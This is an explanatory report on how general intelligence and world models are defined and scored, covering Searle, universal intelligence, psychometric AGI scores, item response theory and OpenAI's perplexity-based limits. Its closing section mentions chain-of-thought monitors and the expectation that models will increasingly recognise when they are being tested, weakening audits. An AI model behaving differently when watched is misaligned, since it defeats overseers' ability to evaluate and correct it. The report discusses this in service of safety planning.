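# Standard tests for strong AI and world models, and what they would make visible

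## What do "strong AI", "world model" and "benchmark" mean?

AI evaluation is the practice of measuring what AI systems can do. Typically a laboratory, government institute or university group gives a system a fixed set of problems, scores the answers, and compares the score with those of other systems or of people. Many tests cover a single skill, such as arithmetic or translation. Others aim to measure general intelligence, the ability to perform or learn a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Still others test world models, which are representations a system can use to predict how an environment changes, particularly in response to actions. Laboratories, governments and outside researchers have not yet agreed on a measure of general intelligence or of world models, partly because they use these terms differently.

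### Two senses of "strong AI"

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the claim that a computer running the right program is a mind that literally understands things and has other cognitive states. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and he did not object to that view.

Searle's case against strong AI is a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with rules, written in English, that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones handed in. The rules identify the symbols only by their shape. Without his knowing it, the people outside are passing him questions. Searle had them ask about a story set in a restaurant, but they could also ask what happens to a glass when somebody pushes it off a table.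 The man follows the rules and hands back symbols which mean that the glass falls and probably breaks. With good enough rules, nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word of them. A computer that runs these rules as a program does only what the man does, so Searle concludes that running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

The best-known objection is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand any Chinese. Philosophers have not settled the matter. The journal printed 27 comments alongside the article. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the literature had grown to more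 than a hundred articles by the mid-1990s.

Whether Searle or his critics are right matters little for measurement. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a computer should count as intelligent if it can pass for a human in written conversation. Searle argued that two systems could both pass this Turing test even though only one of them understands. Any test that records only questions and answers must give both systems the same marks. Searle's critics may read those marks as evidence of a mind and his followers will not, but the marks are not enough to settle the disagreement.

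Later writers used "strong AI" to mean a machine whose abilities match or exceed those of people in every area, regardless of what goes on inside it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms, lists both Searle's definition and one that equates strong AI with human-level AI and superintelligence together. It also reports that people use "strong AI", "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) inconsistently and often interchangeably, and that "AGI" has recently displaced "strong AI". The rest of this report uses "strong AI" only to mean a system with general, human-level capability.

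Even that sense covers definitions that call for different tests. One definition of AGI in the review requires a system that can solve almost all the tasks humans can solve, while another requires a system that can *learn* to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. A long, fixed exam might be enough to test for the first, but the second calls for tasks the system has had no chance to prepare for. Which of the two should count as general intelligence is still disputed.

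### World models

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try out actions on it before trying them in the world. A Stanford policy brief, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of someone who reasons through whether a bridge would work before building it. Similarly, most people who see a glass near the edge of a table can imagine it falling without having to push it, so they move it. AI researchers began giving machines structured models of this kind in the 1960s, but for decades the models worked only in narrow settings with explicit rules. Current systems learn theirs from images, video, sensor readings and records of actions and their outcomes.

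The exact definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by acting and receiving feedback. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the company World Labs, sets out the basic picture in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). An agent (a person, a robot, a program) takes actions. The actions change the state of the world, which is the complete description of what is there at a given moment: every object, position, speed and property. The agent never has access to the state itself, only to observations such as the light reaching an eye or the pixels of a video frame. A world model, at its core, is then a function

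P(s′ | s, a)

which gives the probability of each possible next state s′, given the present state s and an action a.

Suppose an empty glass stands two centimetres from the edge of a table, and the action is a push of ten centimetres towards the edge. A good model might give a probability of 0.97 that the glass falls, 0.02 that it catches on the rim of the table and 0.01 that it stays put. For a push of one centimetre, nearly all the probability should move to "still standing, a little nearer the edge". A system that has only learned that glasses in videos tend to fall will get the first case right and the second wrong, which is why the definition includes the action. Feeding the predicted state back into the function with another action gives a prediction two steps ahead, and a sequence of such predictions is called a rollout. Some versions also predict a reward, a number for how good or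 bad each step, such as breaking the glass, is for the agent.

Because the state is hidden, an agent also needs a way to infer it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the agent keeps a probability for every possible state and revises it with each observation. Someone who knocks the glass with an elbow while looking away might put the chance that it fell at 30 per cent, and then hear a crash. If a falling glass makes that noise nine times in ten, and the noise otherwise occurs one time in a hundred, the probability that the glass fell is now (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.27 / 0.277, or about 97 per cent. A world model in this fuller sense covers how states produce observations as well as how states change.

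A simulator-type world model is a system built to output predicted future states, as video, a 3D scene or a compact set of numbers. A tester can compare these predictions directly with footage of a real glass falling off a table. An internal world model is one that a system may hold even though nobody built it to output simulations. A language model, for example, is trained to predict text, but it will answer that a glass pushed over the edge of a table falls and breaks. It may have worked this out from something like a representation of tables, edges and gravity, or it may have absorbed many sentences about broken glasses. The answer is the same either way, so a tester has to find indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues distinguish language models, which predict text, from world models, which predict how an environment responds to action, but this distinction does not show what a language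 model has learned about the world while learning to predict text.

Li's essay sorts the systems now going by the name of world model according to what they output.

| Kind | Output | The glass on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Images or video for human eyes | A convincing clip of the glass tipping over and shattering |
| Simulator | The state itself: geometry, positions, forces, motion | Where the glass is at each instant, how fast it is moving, where the pieces land |
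| Planner | Actions, given an observation and a goal | The movement by which a robot hand catches the glass or sets it back |

Only the simulator supplies the function P(s′ | s, a) directly. The Shanghai team treats the renderer as the step from state to observation, and the planner as the part that compares possible futures and chooses among them. Li considers simulation the most consequential of the three, but she has a commercial interest in that view, since World Labs sells a system that generates 3D environments. Her warning that developers optimise renderers to look right, rather than to be physically accurate, holds regardless. She also expects the three to merge, because the same knowledge of an object should let a system draw it, predict what a push does to it and plan how to pick it up.

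The Shanghai researchers object that this scheme classifies a model's outputs without specifying what the model consists of. They point to an older division between people who want a world model mainly to understand the present situation and those who want it mainly to predict the next one. A model that tracks all the relevant facts about the glass may still draw it badly, while a video generator that draws it beautifully may lose track of it once a jug passes in front. Someone scoring picture quality will prefer the video generator, but someone who has to control a robot will want the model that tracks the facts.

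According to The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model*, a team from Peking University, the video company Kuaishou, Tsinghua University and other institutions defines a world model as a system that perceives its environment, interacts with it and has long-term memory, all in order to understand and predict how a complex world behaves. The definition accompanies OpenWorldLib, an open-source package for running and comparing world models. The team excludes text-to-video generators because they lack perception and interaction. The exclusion is unlikely to be self-serving, since Kuaishou makes a video generator itself, Kling. Interactive video generation, in which each new frame depends on the earlier frames and the user's commands, still counts. Others have linked text-to-video generators to world models. Many people called OpenAI's Sora, since discontinued, a "world simulator"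 when it was released, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented his company's Veo as a step towards world models.

The line between video generators and world models is not sharp, though. A prompt can describe an action, such as a hand pushing a glass off a table, and the resulting clip is a kind of prediction. But nobody can step in after half a second, put a hand under the glass and see what follows. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* holds that not all video generators are world models in the strict sense, which is tied to decisions, but that they are one route to learning physical regularities from video. The choice of definition affects which systems a test can cover. A test that requires a response to a new action at every step cannot include text-to-video systems, while a test of finished clips can include them but gives little evidence of whether they would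 respond correctly to an intervention.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. A benchmark for the glass could have 500 short videos as its tasks. Each video stops at the moment of the push, and the system has to choose between three outcomes: the glass is still on the table, on the floor in one piece, or on the floor in fragments. If the three outcomes are equally common, guessing earns about 33 per cent, so 40 per cent is a poor score.

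The *scoring rule* alone can change how large an improvement looks. Suppose a benchmark gives credit only for ten correct predictions in a row, and none for nine. A system with an independent 80 per cent chance of being right at each step gets all ten right in about 11 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it does so in about 60 per cent. A modest improvement in skill has raised the score more than fivefold. The Institute for Law & AI review mentions this effect as one reason why abilities can seem to appear suddenly when they have grown smoothly.

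The *harness* is the software around a model during a test, including its instructions, memory, tools and limits. If one laboratory lets the model run a physics program and make ten attempts, and another allows one attempt with no tools, they have measured different things, even if both publish the result under the model's name. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. A model that scores 90 per cent is below the baseline if passers-by who watch each clip once score 95, but well above it if they score 70.

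Videos with one question each also don't test whether a system can choose each action based on the outcome of the one before, which matters in use. A closed-loop test does this, for example by having the system use a robot hand to bring the glass back from the edge, correcting itself as the glass slides.

Four more terms describe how far to trust the result. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure; if every glass that breaks in the videos stands on a steel table, a system can score well by looking at the table. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data. Saturation occurs when the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. A held-out test is one whose items the organisers keep from developers and out of training data.

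The same review cites critics who doubt that leading benchmarks indicate progress towards flexible, general systems, and others who doubt that a machine's result on a human exam, such as the bar exam, means much. On world models, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging whether a system is fit for safety-critical use.

### Why measure both

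This report treats general intelligence and world models together because of an argument that goes back to Craik. An agent that meets a situation for the first time, and cannot risk learning by breaking things, needs something on which to try out its actions. On this view general competence requires a world model, and a theorem gives the claim a precise form under certain assumptions. One of the definitions of AGI in the Institute for Law & AI review is largely a description of a world model. It requires an agent whose model is vastly more accurate than a human's, at least in domains that matter for competition over resources, and makes predictions at least about as fast.

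The rival view is that a large enough stock of learned responses might achieve the same results. Someone can keep glasses safe for years by habitually setting them away from the edge of a table, without predicting anything. The habit fails on a ship in heavy weather, where a glass can slide off from the middle of the table, but a person who can predict the slide will wedge the glass or hold on to it. Both people would get full marks on tests that used only ordinary tables. A system may also predict the slide perfectly but not know how to keep the glass from falling, and a test of prediction alone would miss that.

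## How can general intelligence be turned into a score?

Scoring general intelligence requires deciding which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. If one system never drops a glass but cannot remember a new name, and another remembers new names but drops glasses, neither is more intelligent overall until someone sets the weights. Researchers have derived weights from mathematics, a psychological theory of human abilities, and the statistics of existing benchmarks. Some have abandoned the single score and instead compare systems with people one ability at a time.

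### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) made the most general proposal, and one of the oldest, in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

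The setting is the reinforcement learning loop, with each reward between 0 and 1. The environment sets the goal by determining what earns a reward. Almost any game, exam or job fits this form. In one example, the player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, an agent does best by guessing one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results will eventually beat one that doesn't.

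The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the "reference machine". Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

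Some weighting like this is unavoidable, since nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter base theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then 58. People who write intelligence tests already reward the use of Occam's razor by marking 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter's weights reward it in machines.

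A toy version with three environments, of 3, 5 and 10 bits, shows how much more the simple ones count. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist that collects the full reward in the most complicated environment and nothing in the other two scores about 0.001. A modest learner that collects 0.6 in the simplest, 0.4 in the next and nothing in the third scores 0.075 + 0.0125, or about 0.09. For the same reason, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a program that keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation. A program whose table goes two steps back ranks higher, because it can learn that alternating between two actions brings reward. One that also looks two rewards ahead ranks higher still, because it will climb a playground slide for no reward to get the larger reward of sliding down. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent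 with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward, ranks highest. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank. They suspect that human brains, which specialise in what human senses deliver, might not rank very high.

No one can calculate Υ exactly. Establishing K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the same environment, but some of the shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test. Mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence, although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence meets it. This is a fair defence of Υ as a definition, but laboratories still need a test they can run.

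Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a version of the measure that can be run on a computer. They generate random programs in a language with eight symbols, treat each program as an environment, let the agent play in it, and average the rewards. This method produces short programs more often than long ones in the proportion the measure requires, so the average needs no further weighting. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond, and about 90 per cent stay within the limit. They also run every program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

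The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem than the computation. An environment with a short description in one programming language may have a long one in another, so its weight depends on the language. Tasks involving lists would dominate the score on a machine resembling the language Lisp, while a machine resembling Prolog would favour tasks involving logical rules. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple.

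In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. Every agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. AIXI scores close to zero on some machines. For example, an environment might give the full reward if the agent's first action is "left" and none if it is "right", whatever the agent does afterwards. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, any agent that begins with "left" scores above 0.999 and any agent that begins with "right" scores below 0.001. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

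A defender can plausibly answer that such machines are contrived and that a natural one would give sensible rankings, but nobody has managed to define "natural". One attempt ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another, but it failed because the calculation never settles on a stable ranking. Another idea is to accept only machines that have a short description on some standard machine, but the choice of standard machine is also arbitrary. Improving the agent doesn't solve the problem either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration eases AIXI's problems with a bad starting point, but the score itself still depends on the machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which there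 is no argument left for these particular weights. The formula precisely states what generality could mean, but somebody still has to choose which environments matter.

### A score from human psychometrics

Psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, offers a list of tasks that weren't designed for AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many different tests and working out which results rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow it, at least implicitly.

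Hendrycks and colleagues test ten domains and give each a tenth of the total. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which compares them with a standard list of 16 broad human abilities, the six that they dropped are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch. The scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, look like this:

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
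|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
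| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Judge whether a video is physically plausible | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage within a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The current version of *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent, though some papers cite 58. Neither figure applies to the newer models that have since appeared.

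The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be odd in a human. Hendrycks and colleagues call such profiles "jagged". They also warn that developers can hide gaps with workarounds. A model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a very long record of its earlier work each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can use a search engine. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

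The score is less informative about world models. Hendrycks and colleagues connect one task with world-model research, judging whether a video is physically plausible, but it is one of five kinds of task that share the four points for visual perception. The question about the glass bottle falls under general knowledge, and a system can answer it from having read about broken bottles.

*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. A tester picks the best available tests for each task and grades the system by hand. This makes the score harder to game, since developers cannot train on the exact questions, and it lets the tests improve over time. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores, a drawback for a measure that several laboratories or countries would want to share. Their examples are also in English and assume a particular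 culture.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, counts it as a strength that the ten domains come from an existing theory. This prevents anyone from dropping the domains that a favoured system fails. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether performance on request is enough. For example, a system may plan a journey flawlessly when asked but never notice on its own that it needs a plan.

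Many of the objections concern the weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability. A system with full marks for every kind of reasoning but no ability to sense or move would get 50 per cent on that score, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills. They say that other weightings could be reasonable and that equal weights put breadth first. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) considers a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage. Speed adds nine points to its total, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent at all. He also objects that the test takes place only once.

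Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point about memory. They write that a system with a total of 90 per cent and a zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. That is good advice, but people who want to compare systems will keep quoting the total.

### Averages and gaps

A different formula for the total might solve this. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average assumes what it ought to test, namely that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. He replaces it with a family of averages known as power means. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ,

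AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. At p = 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more.

A system that scores 80 per cent in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 72 per cent. Its generalised mean with p = 0.5 is about 65 per cent, and its geometric mean is 0 because one score is 0. A system with 72 per cent in all ten domains would score 72 per cent on all three, so the first system's averages differ only because its domain scores are uneven.

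Fourati then averages AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives a single figure that he calls the area under the curve (AUC). Applied to the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, with the older total for GPT-5, the method gives the following percentages:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
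| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 7 | 24 |

By this measure, GPT-5 is less than a quarter of the way to AGI instead of more than half. Its geometric mean in the table is 16, although its zero for memory storage should make the mean 0, as in the worked example. The mean is 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the calculation from failing. With a number a hundred times smaller, the same scores would give a geometric mean of about 10. The AUC also depends to some extent on this arbitrary constant.

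The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. If the system in the worked example improved from 0 to 1 per cent in its missing domain, its arithmetic mean would barely move, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 52. So slight an improvement in memory seems unlikely to matter that much. Fourati acknowledges that the strict averages are too punishing and offers the AUC as a compromise, but with the AUC the total still depends heavily on how precisely a tester can tell no ability from very little.

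Fourati checks the measure against other tests. GPT-5's 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to the roughly 10 and 18 per cent that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to its 6 per cent on a hard collection of reasoning problems. These two matches are arguably weak evidence for the measure, because a test's designers decide how hard to make it, and the agreement would disappear if the puzzles were easier.

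The underlying disagreement is about whether gaps matter as much in machines as in people. Fourati points out that human abilities depend on one another and that a severe deficit in one usually impairs the rest. But GPT-5 scored zero for memory and full marks in mathematics, so the same dependence does not obviously hold for machines. Whether a workaround fills a gap depends on the task, so no choice of p can settle it in advance. For example, a long written record may make up for missing memory in an afternoon's programming but be useless in a job that takes a year to learn.

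### Comparison with people

Both of these totals treat 100 per cent as the level of a well-educated adult, though no adults were tested. Google DeepMind has worked on a more direct comparison with people. Its paper *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, rates systems separately on performance and generality, so a chess program can rank very high on the first and very low on the second. On performance, a "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The scheme provides terms for describing progress, but no set of tests for deciding which level a system has reached.

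*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to get the measurements. It was co-written by Shane Legg, who had proposed universal intelligence with Hutter. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and holding back an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

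The procedure has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability, and the tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them. They should be held out, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

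Suppose 1,000 people take part, and a system beats 620 of them on reasoning, 990 on memory and 80 on learning. This puts it at the 62nd, 99th and 8th percentiles in three of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues would say the system has a significant weakness because it falls below the median in learning, and would expect it to struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further scrutiny before concluding anything from that result.

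Being above the median in all ten abilities is a demanding criterion. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would meet it. People who do well in one tend to do well in others, so the true share is larger, but it must still be well below half. A system that fails this criterion may therefore be no more uneven than many of the people it is compared with.

The score also depends on which people are in the sample. If the testers recruited only university graduates, the same system would probably drop several places on reasoning without having changed. Percentiles also give the same mark to any two systems that beat everyone in the sample, even if one is far better. Legg and Hutter raised this problem in 2007, when they rejected IQ-type scores for machines because some machines might outperform others by orders of magnitude. A supporter of the newer framework can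 answer that it is meant to test whether a system has reached human level, and that percentiles show this in terms an outsider understands. However, percentiles are poorly suited to tracking progress beyond that level.

Burnell and colleagues also differ from Hendrycks and colleagues over what to test. They evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest and because people will use the whole system. A built-in search engine would then count towards a system's memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would see it as covering up a weakness. Burnell and colleagues admit that, under their approach, a model seems to become more intelligent when someone gives it a better harness. The two frameworks also treat speed differently. It makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately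 from the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and the network connection.

The framework is still a plan. The paper profiles three hypothetical systems, and some of the tests needed to profile a real one do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find good benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are public, which exposes them to contamination. DeepMind is working with academic researchers on held-out tests to fill the gaps. The lack of good tests for learning is a particular problem because some definitions of AGI depend on the ability to learn new tasks. François Chollet, a computer scientist who designed a test around that ability, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

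### Pooling existing benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, uses existing tests, but few models have taken the same ones. Developers stop running a benchmark once it is saturated, and older models never took the newer, harder tests. Averaging the available scores would favor models that took easy tests.

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. In its simplest form,

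expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a test should get 50 per cent, and the expected score rises towards 100 as the model's ability pulls ahead. Suppose there are two models and two tests, with one result missing:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 50% |
| Model B | not taken | 62% |

A's average score is higher than B's, 69 per cent against 62, only because A also took the easy test. If A's ability is set at 0 in the formula, its 50 per cent on the hard test puts that test's difficulty at 0 as well. A scored 88 per cent on the easy test, which requires a lead of about 2 over the difficulty, so that test's difficulty is about −2. B's 62 per cent on the hard test requires a lead of about 0.5, so B's ability is 0.5, higher than A's. The formula also predicts B's missing score on the easy test, where a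 lead of 2.5 should give about 92 per cent. With hundreds of scores, no set of values fits perfectly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that fit best.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how Epoch uses such a method to place models and benchmarks from different periods on one scale. The models' estimated ability rose in a roughly straight line over time, although the calculation doesn't use dates or computing power. Epoch publishes a regularly updated version with rescaled numbers, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

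The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as was the choice of 0 for A's ability in the example. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8 and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scores 142.3, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the latest score, 167 for that model. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1 and by about 16 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra means that they are a little closer together on the scale than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are 20 points apart, not that GPT-6 Astra is 17 per cent more intelligent than GPT-5.

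It is hard to say what such a gap means in practice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the ECI with the time horizon used by the research organisation METR. This measure expresses a model's ability as the time skilled people need for the tasks it can complete. The ECI has no such link to anything outside the benchmarks, but Epoch can combine many more tests in it, including ones that people haven't been timed on.

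There is some evidence that the results do not depend on Epoch's choices. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of the models that academic papers evaluate, repeated part of its analysis with a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and two of its main results kept the same direction. However, that index covered only 55 per cent of the papers, and two composites can miss the same things if they draw on similar tests.

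The method also assumes that one number can sum up a model's ability, which psychologists and AI researchers dispute. In the example, the prediction of 92 per cent for model B holds only if both tests draw on the same ability. If the hard test is programming and the easy one is writing, B may be good at programming but not at writing. The index is also limited to what the benchmarks in its pool test. Epoch's benchmarks fall into five groups: coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which a system carries out a series of actions. No group is devoted to long-term memory or hearing, so a model could improve a great deal at either without its score changing much.

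## Could prediction error serve as a common measure?

All the scores described so far depend on somebody's choice of tasks and weights. A tester can also score a language model without setting it tasks, by measuring its prediction error on text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes this error as a metric for comparing models from different developers. He also wants developers to use it, alongside other measurements, to agree on limits to how far they go.

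### How the figure is calculated

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each one, and averages the results. For a text of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, this gives

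L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | all the tokens before tᵢ)

L is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and its unit is the nat. Suppose a model has read the word "The", and the text continues "glass hit the floor":

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| glass | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| hit | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| floor | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 1.91 |

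Many words can follow "The", so even a good model has a high prediction error on "glass". After "hit the", the word "floor" is fairly predictable, so the error is low. A model that assigned probability 1 to every correct token would score 0.

Ordinary perplexity is e^L, which is about 6.8 here. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.8 equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of 0.761 for GPT-6.2, which is a perplexity of about 2.14. This is much lower than in the example because OpenAI tests its models on computer code, which is more regular than prose, since open brackets have to be closed and variables keep their names.

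OpenAI measures its base models, which have learned to predict text in a long first phase called pretraining but have not had the later training that makes them into assistants and reasoners.

### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which Hindustan Times describes as held out from training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI currently relies on it most to judge its progress in pretraining. He links several of the figures to abilities that appeared at about the same time:

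| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.761 | 2.14 | Important results on open mathematical problems |
| Unreleased model | 0.732 | 2.08 | None given |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | "Further transformative capabilities", not specified |

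The unreleased model is nearly halfway from GPT-6.2 to the top of the expected window. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. But AI systems have already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

He expects those contributions to grow. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before one of them, at about 0.76, began to solve them in quick succession. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027. AI would also help with safety research, but he doubts it would do so fast enough to keep up.

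He therefore proposes limits. Developers would commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their systems. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then set a further limit and a further milestone. He also wants them to agree, before anyone uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to attack one another's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe to use. He expects current methods of auditing a model's behaviour to work less well as perplexity falls, partly because models will get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

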